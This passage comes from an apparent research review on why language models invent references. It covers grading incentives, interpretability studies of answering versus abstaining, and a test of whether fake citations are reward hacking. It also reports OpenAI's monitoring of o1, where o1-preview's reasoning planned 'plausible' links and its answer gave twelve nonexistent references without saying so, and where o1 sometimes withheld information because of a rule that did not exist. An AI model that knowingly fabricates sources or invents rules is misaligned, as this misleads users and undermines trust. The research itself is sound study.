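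Giving up calibration is not enough either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that often produces statements absent from its training text will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. The proof assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second assumption is too strong for references, because an unseen paper by two people who often write together is more likely to exist than one by two strangers. Even so, a model is unlikely to guess the reference for a real paper that is absent from its training text.

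### Are references arbitrary facts?

The seen-once bound fits birthdays better than it fits references. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They argued that most publications appear in training text more than once. Even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several scholarly indexes. They concluded that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles", except perhaps for very recent publications.

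They also suggested that limited capacity could be a cause. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles in the world, but it has to use the same parameters for grammar, programming, history and everything else. The 2025 argument includes this possibility too. If a type of model cannot represent the difference between valid and invalid statements, it will often misjudge them, however often the facts appear in training.

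The best evidence on capacity is *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), in which Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. They scored each of the 8,913 references they received for accuracy and relevance, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 16 models they analysed most closely, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained about 60 percent of the variation in scores. A tenfold increase in model size had about three times the effect of a tenfold increase in publications.

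Larger models also remember papers that are less famous. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, while those that Llama 3.1 405B named had a median of 806. The 405B model has about 50 times as many parameters. Whether a model remembers a paper therefore depends on the model's size as well as on how often the paper appears in the training text.

The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave on political science, eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

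The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaged 0.85, and large closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The school dropout request is also harder because ten relevant references would be almost a third of everything published on the topic.

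Smith co-founded SourceVerify, the service that checked the references. Smith's four co-authors compared its verdicts with human judgments on 288 references and found that it missed 17 real papers but never accepted a fabricated one. The number of publications is only a rough guide to what the training text contained, since none of the developers gave the researchers access to it.

The two causes probably apply to different papers. The training text may mention last month's article or an obscure report only once or not at all, and the seen-once argument covers those cases well. It may contain the reference for an ordinary paper with 50 citations many times, so limited capacity more likely explains why the model cannot reproduce it. Training text also contains some false references, which a model can copy. The mathematical argument does not cover these because it is based on the assumption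 that all the training text is true.

### Does "autocomplete" explain it?

The common claim that language models invent references because they are only a kind of autocomplete is partly true. Once a model has written "Chitturi, P.," it has to continue, and there may be no real reference that begins that way.

However, predicting one token at a time is not the underlying cause. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training a model to predict each next token is mathematically the same as training it to match whole documents. Kalai and Vempala conclude that the token-by-token method makes no difference statistically. Kalai and colleagues add that people also speak one word at a time. Their argument would also apply to a system that produced a whole reference at once, if it were trained to fit the same text.

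Older autocomplete systems did not have this problem in the same form. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two and mostly produced gibberish that nobody would mistake for a reference. A model must learn the form and vocabulary of real references very well to invent a convincing one.

Writing token by token may still add errors. Kalai and Vempala accept that the networks behind current models can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so a model may start a sentence that it cannot finish accurately.

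### The Rutgers study of nine models

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a reference go wrong. The Rutgers University researchers asked nine open models for references on 50 computer-science topics without letting them search. They requested lists of 5, 10 and 15 references in each of eight citation styles, which gave 108,000 references. They used software to look up each one in OpenAlex and a separate model with web search to recheck the doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93 percent.

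The table shows the percentage of references with each field correct for three of the models. Qwen3-30B appears as both a base model and the chat model made from it.

| Model | References requested | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 5 | 16.0 | 39.8 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 54.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 15 | 13.1 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
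| Qwen3-30B, base | 5 | 19.2 | 38.9 | 57.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 15 | 10.3 | 26.6 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, chat | 5 | 15.5 | 33.0 | 55.2 | 47.3 | 33.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, chat | 15 | 9.1 | 25.9 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 20.2 | 3.1 |

Every model got the authors right least often, at every list length. Leaving DOIs aside, the venue (the journal or conference) usually came next, and titles and years were more accurate. Chen and colleagues report that this order held everywhere, but in their own figures one 14-billion-parameter model got slightly more venues than titles right on the two longer lists. The rank of DOIs varied. With 15 references, DOI accuracy ranged from 6.4 to 53.5 percent across models, and in most of the tests it was lower than venue accuracy.

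The author scores look worse partly because a paper may have a dozen authors, and a strict comparison would reject the whole list for one wrong name. Niimi scored first authors and co-authors separately and found that models learn the first author much earlier than the co-authors. Many of the failures in the Rutgers study may therefore be lists with the correct first author.

A model can often get the year right without remembering the paper. If most work on a topic appeared within five years, a random guess among those years would be right about a fifth of the time.

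All nine models had a smaller share of fully correct references when the list was longer. Accuracy was highest for the first two references, dropped sharply at the third and then stayed about level. Those two make up 40 percent of a list of five but only 13 percent of a list of 15. This may also explain why *GhostCite* found no consistent difference between lists of 10, 20 and 30, since even its shortest list went well past the first two.

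Citation style had no measurable effect. The largest difference between any two styles was less than four percentage points for every field. But the models had to put their answers into the same five labelled fields whatever style the prompt requested, so the style had little opportunity to matter. The result shows that naming APA or IEEE in the prompt does not change what a model recalls, but the test did not cover how models behave when they write out a formatted bibliography.

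The base and chat versions of Qwen3-30B performed almost alike. With five references, 5.0 percent of the base model's were fully correct, compared with 6.8 percent of the chat model's. The base model did better on authors, venues, titles and years, but the chat model came out ahead overall because it got more DOIs right. In this pair, chat training neither caused the problem nor did much to fix it. That fits the view that the errors begin in pretraining, though this is only one pair of models.

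Training a model to imitate step-by-step reasoning seemed to reduce recall. In lists of five references, a version of Qwen2.5-32B with this training got 4.0 percent fully correct, compared with 10.5 percent for the ordinary chat version. Most of the difference came from DOI accuracy, which fell from 54.9 to 23.8 percent. The reasoning version was slightly more accurate on authors and years.

These models are all fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the percentages do not apply to the largest models. In the study by Smith and colleagues, SourceVerify fully confirmed 72 percent of the references from Llama 405B, though the two studies used different topics and checks. The ranking of the fields is more likely to hold for larger models than the percentages are.

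### Signals of error inside the models

Chen and colleagues also examined whether a model's internal activity differs between correct and incorrect fields. They fed references back into Qwen2.5-32B and recorded its activity at each of its 64 layers, or successive stages of processing. They trained probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to tell from that activity whether a field was wrong. AUC is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen wrong field as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

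Each probe worked well on its own field, with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92, but scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. The model therefore seems to have no single internal signal that marks a reference as invented, and an error in the author field looks different from an error in the title. The probes transferred better between fields when the researchers repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B, so the separation may be specific to particular models.

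The probes read activity from text that already contains the completed field, so they do not show that a model detects an error before making it. They may also pick up superficial clues. The probe for years worked best at the second of the 64 layers, where the model has done little processing, so it may partly have learned which years tend to be wrong.

To test cause and effect, the researchers looked for neurons, the small computing units within each layer, whose activity correlated with errors. From 1.77 million neurons, they selected 30 to 224 for each citation field. Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four reduced correct titles from 76.3 to 4.7 percent. It also reduced correct author lists from 17.5 percent to zero, so some of the effect was probably general damage to the model.

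Switching the neurons off is a better test, and the results were mixed. Correct titles rose from 76.3 to 82.8 percent and correct author lists from 17.5 to 23.7 percent. DOIs barely changed, while years and venues became slightly less accurate. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made all five fields less accurate. Switching off the selected neurons gave better results than switching off random ones for four fields and the same result for venues, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). Each version of the test involved only about 100 references, so the improvement in titles amounts to six or seven references.

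## Why the model gives a reference instead of saying it has none

Gaps in a model's memory explain why it can't give the right reference, but not why it gives a wrong one when it could answer that it doesn't know or has no source. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The three different dates suggest that the model had never memorised the right one, yet it answered every time despite the instruction.

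Chat models sometimes decline to answer, so something must lead them to answer in other cases. Part of the explanation is probably how developers score them. Another part is inside the model, where researchers have found signals that it can't answer a question, and have seen it answer anyway.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right scores 0.01 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the 2025 paper.

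They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the test once with the questions alone and once with an added instruction to make a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
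| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess cut its abstentions by about 62 percentage points but raised its correct answers by only 5.8 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, and the accuracy score gave it no credit for that.

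Kalai and colleagues also checked the grading of ten influential tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which another language model marks replies to real user requests out of ten. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Language models that mark answers also sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, which further rewards bluffing. The researchers looked at these tests in mid-2025, and at least one prominent test now penalises wrong answers (AA-Omniscience, described below).

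A test score can shape a model even if it isn't used in training, because developers keep the training data and methods that raise scores and drop those that lower them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because Kalai and colleagues did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often they guessed.

They did test whether accuracy scores would lead a developer to reject a method that reduces errors. They had four models answer every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its own two answers, and the system abstained if they disagreed. This check reduced wrong answers in all four models but also removed some correct ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 percent and GPT-5's from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When they deducted a point for each error,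 the check improved every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question.

When a user asks for ten references, the model has to choose ten times between guessing and saying it has none. If it can recall only four papers, stopping there looks like a failure to follow the instruction, whereas six more plausible entries might include a real one. Kalai and colleagues point out that web access doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

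### What changes when errors cost points

The alternative is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is:

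*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is zero when *p* equals *t* and positive only when *p* is larger, so answering raises the expected score exactly when the model's confidence is above the threshold. Suppose a model can produce a reference with 40 percent confidence.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Average score for giving the reference | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Give it |
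| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 | Abstain |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The paper's first version mistakenly gives the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, and the 2026 version corrects this. With a penalty of 2, a model that was 70 percent sure would gain by answering, even though it was below the stated threshold.

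Some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Earlier tests of language models have done so too, but usually without stating the penalty in the prompt. No single policy is best in that case, because a model that guesses freely outscores a cautious one only when the penalty is small. If the prompt states the penalty, the model can adjust how readily it guesses.

In practice, models adjust too little. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at the two highest thresholds, where an error costs 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. The double-answer check raised their scores at every threshold.

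This means that telling a model to cite only papers it is sure of will help less than it should. Naser's prompts included such an instruction, and many of the references still failed his checks. The scoring rule also has no category for a reference to a real paper with a wrong page number, which is far more useful to a reader than a reference to an invented paper.

### How a familiar name led Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer

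The incentive argument treats the model as a test-taker and leaves out what happens inside the network when it answers or abstains. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with a particular concept, such as Texas or rhyming. They built a simplified copy of the network to see how features affect one another, then tested their findings by strengthening or weakening features in the real model.

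In one test, the researchers used the name Michael Batkin, which the model did not recognise. When they left out the formatting that marks a conversation and had the model continue a sentence about the sport he plays, it wrote "pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user's question, it apologised and wrote that it could find no record of him. The researchers attribute the difference to chat training, which discourages made-up answers when the model is acting as an assistant.

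A group of "can't answer" features led to the apology. General features of the conversation format activate them, so they seem to be on by default for any question a user asks. The unfamiliar name strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, which in one version was chess. Weakening the same features in the Jordan question sometimes made the model express doubt.

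This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

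In the Karpathy case, several of the known-answer and known-person features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer and known-person features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. Activating the same features in the Batson question led it to make up an answer. The model had apparently treated recognising the author as knowing his papers. Once it had begun to answer, a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a reasonable guess.

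This is the most direct evidence available on why a model names a paper when it could decline, but it is one example in one model. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases. To get clear effects, they also had to change the features by much more than the features normally vary. Activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the network must contribute.

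If the explanation holds more widely, models may be especially likely to invent references when asked for papers by famous authors. A researcher's name may appear on thousands of web pages in the training data, while the model has memorised only a few of their titles. Requests by topic may work in a similar way, since "papers on customer lifetime value" contains no unfamiliar name to strengthen the "can't answer" features. But Lindsey and colleagues traced only requests by author, so applying the explanation to topics is a guess.

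### Base models already separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones

Chat training seems to build on something already in the model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied the small open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and did a similar analysis of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They left out the rest.

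They then searched the base models' activity for directions, which are patterns that can be added to or removed from a network's internal state. Some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them separated the two for all four kinds of things. One unknown-name direction was active on "20 Angry Men" but not on the real film title *12 Angry Men*.

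The same directions affect whether the chat models abstain. Without intervention, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined some of the researchers' 100 questions about unknown people and things. When they strengthened the unknown-name direction, it declined almost all of them, and the same change could make it decline a question about where LeBron James was born. When they removed the direction from the model's weights, it abstained much less often. Strengthening the known-name direction had a smaller effect, but it did lead the model to invent a baseball career and a date of birth for Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player.

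Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reuses a distinction the base model has already learned. If so, the model can already tell when a name is unfamiliar, and developers only have to teach it to act on that. But their method needed very strong interventions, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

The researchers also looked at questions that a Gemma chat model had answered instead of declining. One internal feature, which responds to phrases such as "for reasons unknown" in ordinary text, tended to differ between right and wrong answers. As an error detector, it had an AUC of 0.73, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Asking the model is less useful. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film, it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown ones.

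The four categories did not include scholarly papers, and a reference is a harder case than a film because the model has to produce the title itself. The question may therefore contain no unfamiliar name to recognise. After the model has written a false reference, there may be no single warning sign, since Chen and colleagues found different internal signals for errors in different fields.

### The commit-abstain study

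*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) examines how the push to answer and the push to abstain combine. The researchers tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The questions came from three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable ones. In the first, the unanswerable questions have no definite answer. In the second, the unanswerable questions come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. In the third, the collection's creators removed a document needed to work out the answer.

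The study measures whether a model is more likely to answer or abstain just before it writes the first token of its reply. Some first tokens typically begin an abstention, such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and Nguyen and colleagues treat all others as the start of an answer. They subtract the score of the most likely abstaining token from the score of the most likely answering token. A positive difference predicts that the model will answer. These predictions matched what the models did in 97.6 percent of cases.

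The difference was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did have some information about which questions they could not answer. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81 and did better than chance for every model on every collection. But it was still positive for an average of 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

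The models also made the opposite mistake, abstaining on about 32 percent of the held-out test questions they could have answered. Training them simply to abstain more would therefore reduce wrong answers but also make them abstain on more questions they could answer.

To find which parts of the network affect whether it answers or abstains, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates to open, and separately to close, and noted which ones resisted. About 5 percent of the components in a typical model had gates that resisted. Some of these components promoted answering and others abstaining.

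The two groups act at different stages. Through roughly the first 80 percent of the layers, contributions towards answering build up whether the model goes on to answer or abstain. When it correctly abstains, late components then shift the balance sharply towards abstaining. When it wrongly answers, the balance keeps moving towards answering until about 90 percent of the way through the layers, and the later correction is too small to reverse it.

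As expected, amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold reduced wrongly answered questions from 29.6 to 19.7 percent but raised needless abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Amplifying the answering components did the reverse. At extreme strengths, the answering components could almost eliminate needless abstention, but the abstaining components could not eliminate wrong answers even when the researchers amplified them a thousandfold.

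The components that push towards answering evidently also help to detect when an answer is possible. When the researchers removed them, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse, and became much worse at separating the two kinds of question.

The models' internal signals contained more information than their replies reflected. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the contributions of these components and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for the models' own preferences, and it cut needless abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. The classifier had learned from labelled examples in the same collections, so some of the gain could come from recognising their style of question. On two collections it had not seen, the average gain fell to 6.9 percentage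 points.

### Why the 27 percent does not carry over to references

A request for five papers on heart failure is answerable, because thousands exist. The model goes wrong by failing to recall them. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their 27 percent is not an estimate of how often models invent references. A model could recognise that a question has an answer, start writing, and only then fail to recall the papers.

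The timing also differs, because the study measures one decision made before the reply begins. In a list of references, the model may remember the first two papers and so have good reason to begin. To avoid inventing the third, it would have to stop partway through a list the user expects to be longer. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply at the third reference, where a decision to stop would matter. The studies of internal signals described here did not examine that decision.

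It is also uncertain how far the results apply to the large models behind the leading chatbots. Nguyen and colleagues found the same kind of components in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the classifier improved decisions by 6.3 points on average. Within each family, the larger models generally separated answerable from unanswerable questions better, which is encouraging, but all of these models are small by current standards. Researchers outside the companies can't inspect the weights of the leading closed models, so the evidence about those models comes mostly from their answers.

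### How often leading models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tests models from many developers. Its AA-Omniscience test has 6,000 expert-level questions in business, law, health, humanities, science and engineering, and software engineering, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* (2026). One of its measures, the "hallucination rate", is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained. A model that never abstains has a rate near 100 percent, and one that abstains whenever it would be wrong has a rate of zero.

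The rates of leading models vary widely. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives figures for the three models that led the test in April 2026. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86 percent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 50 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 36 percent.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, the highest share at the time. Its hallucination rate was 86 percent, so it gave wrong answers to about 37 percent of all questions (86 percent of the remaining 43) and abstained on most of the other 6 percent. About 39 percent of the answers it gave were wrong. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows,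 so a useless model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

For this reason Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-5.5 scored 20, which is its 57 percent of correct answers minus its 37 percent of wrong ones. This scoring deducts one point per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the rule above. No model had higher accuracy than GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 4.7 got a better combined score, 26, because it guessed less often.

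The questions are about facts, not references, so the 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 is not a rate of false references. A model that declines to answer an obscure legal question might still invent papers to complete a list of ten. A lower rate is a reason to expect fewer false references, but someone would have to test that directly.

The results do suggest that developers can change how often a model abstains without reducing what it knows. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Both figures are for maximum effort, the setting at which a model reasons most before it answers. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change in training was responsible.

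## Whether models invent sources in order to seem credible

The statement that a language model invents sources in order to seem credible combines three claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. It is natural to describe a model this way because a person who made up a journal article would probably be trying to impress someone.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| An invented reference makes an answer more convincing | An experiment in which people rate answers with relevant sources, useless sources and no sources |
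| Training rewarded answers that look well sourced | Two models trained alike, except that only one of them loses reward when a source does not exist |
| The model has information that a reference is invented and gives it anyway | A trace of that information in its reasoning or internal activity, and a test of whether the trace affects the answer |

### How citations affect readers

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with 303 people. Each participant asked ten questions of their own, and GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences. The researchers' website then added zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links from a web search on the answer, while others saw links picked at random from searches on earlier participants' questions.

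Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though they trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Participants could see a citation's web address by holding the mouse over it, but they did this for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.77 percent). When they looked at random links, they rated their trust in the answers at an average of 7.55 out of 10, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. People who already doubted an answer had more reason to look, so this doesn't prove that looking lowered their trust.

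The links led to real pages, so the experiment did not test invented sources. But an invented article looks the same as a real one to a reader who doesn't check, so the result probably applies to invented sources too. It is good evidence that false references can make an answer more convincing, but no evidence about why a model writes them.

### Whether raters reward citations

Developers train chat models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, so if raters prefer answers with citations, the model could learn to include them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 such choices from users who compared answers by anonymous models with web search. Users tended to prefer the answer with more citations.

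The researchers then had a language model check whether the cited pages in about 800 conversations supported the claims. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 in their statistical model of users' votes, where zero would mean no relationship. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient, 0.273. Citations that contradicted the claim made no clear difference. These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

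Experts who can consult the sources seem less easily swayed by citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices by researchers between answers to scientific questions. Researchers were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an answer that had one standard deviation more citations than the other, but 1.8 points more likely to choose one whose citations were spread over more sources. In a smaller collection of 169 choices, experts also penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list.

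Developers also use language models as raters, and the four that Hou and colleagues tested did not penalise these mismatches in the same way. When the researchers scrambled the words of the titles or changed the years in an answer's reference list, the models became 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the links between references, so that each title had the wrong address, reduced the likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two of the four models. None of the models could look anything up. A well-formed invented reference has no scrambled title to reveal it, so raters like these would probably often miss it.

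Other tests of model raters give mixed results. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), GPT-4o-mini did not rate answers higher when genuine references were added. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step were more easily swayed by false appeals to authority on factual questions than on questions of preference.

Developers can train a model to cite as people prefer. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) describes doing so with 6,000 sentences that people labelled. But whether ordinary chat training rewards citations depends on who rates the answers and whether they check the sources. The leading companies have not published the preference data behind their current models.

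### Naboulsi's test of reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while failing at what the measure was meant to capture. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether invented references fit this description. The main experiment used 12 open models from three families, each followed from the base model through successive stages of chat training. The 900 questions covered US case law, science and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had obscure ones and a third had no correct source.

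Naboulsi gave the models each question both alone and with a request for at least two academic citations. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated reference.

| Models | Question alone | With a request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Models after chat training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The questions already concerned published work, so even the plain version encouraged models to give references. The base models rarely cited anything, so their low rates don't show that they were careful. When Naboulsi added three more models, the rate for one base model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8 to 71.7 percent, much like a chat model's.

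A request for citations also produces a longer answer, which leaves more room for mistakes. To test the effect of length, Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The chat-trained models fabricated references in 45 percent of these answers, 28 percentage points less than when asked for citations, so length can explain only part of the increase.

The timing only partly fits the reward explanation. Most of the rise in fabricated references came in the first stage of chat training, when the models learned from sample conversations and had not yet been rewarded for one answer over another. The next stage, training on preferences, did increase citing. In the OLMo family, the average rose from 0.76 to 1.33 citations per answer, as we would expect if the preferred answers tended to have more sources.

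Naboulsi also built a scorer that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It scored the final chat model's answer higher than the base model's in 86 percent of pairs. Among pairs with the same number of citations, that fell to 52 percent, so the scores depended mostly on the number of citations. A reward that counts sources without checking them would therefore favour models that invent more. But no developer is known to have used a scorer like this.

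Naboulsi predicted from the reward explanation that chat training would increase fabrication most for questions with obscure real sources, where the incentive to invent one is strongest. The increase was not largest for those questions. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that chat training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model told to cite sources will invent them when it can't recall any. The control for length does not rule this out. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" to be reward hacking, and notes that a proper test would have to change the reward during training.

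The rates are rough. In a sample of 150 references that Naboulsi labelled alone, the automated check found 78 percent of the fabricated ones and misclassified some real ones as fabricated. The study did not test closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

### OpenAI's monitoring of o1

None of this shows whether a model has any information that a particular reference is invented. The first direct evidence came from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For the o1 system card, a safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI (2024) used GPT-4o to search the reasoning and answers in 102,443 conversations for cases in which o1 knowingly gave false information or left out something important.

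OpenAI's check of o1's reasoning flagged 180 conversations. OpenAI classed 43 of them, or 0.04 percent of all the conversations checked, as "intentional hallucinations", in which the reasoning contained evidence that the model was making information up. These occurred mainly when users asked for articles, websites or books that o1 couldn't look up. In most of the other flagged cases, the model withheld something because of a rule that did not exist.

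The rate was about nine times higher in o1-preview, an earlier version. In the o1-preview card, OpenAI (2024) reported 389 intentional hallucinations among the same number of conversations, or 0.38 percent. The o1 card gives new counts but still describes the tested answers as o1-preview's, apparently because OpenAI reused the text.

Both percentages are shares of all conversations, including those where nobody asked for a source. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests for references there were. If 1 percent of conversations had contained such a request, and every flagged case came from those, the rate per request would be about 4 percent for o1 and 38 percent for o1-preview.

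### Two examples from the system cards

At the end of a long conversation about detectors in the o1 card, the user asked for papers on the problem. One reference in the reply was to a 2018 article on X-ray optics by D. A. Souza and R. F. Santos in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, with volume, issue and page numbers and a summary of what the paper supposedly discusses. OpenAI did a quick search for the article and did not find it.

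OpenAI writes that o1's reasoning suggests it knew that it could not make up or find references. But the published extract doesn't contain that admission. OpenAI replaced part of the reasoning with a short description, and in the rest o1 only plans references on the topics of the conversation. From the extract alone, a reader could not tell this case from an ordinary failure of memory.

The o1-preview card has a much clearer example. A user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. The model's reasoning included a call for "actual or plausible links", followed by a note that "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". The answer listed 12 references that OpenAI says do not exist. One was an "Ultimate Fudgy Brownies Recipe" from Sally's Baking Addiction, with a web address and a description of its tips. The answer did not mention that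 the model couldn't look up links.

### Was the model deceiving the user?

OpenAI found it encouraging that the monitor caught no case of o1 trying to deceive users "for reasons other than satisfying the user request". Critics replied that someone who asks for references wants real ones, so an invented link can't satisfy the request. One of them asked o1-preview whether users want valid web addresses or plausible ones, and it answered that they generally expect valid ones. The model could give this answer when asked directly, but that doesn't show that the same information played any part in the brownie answer.

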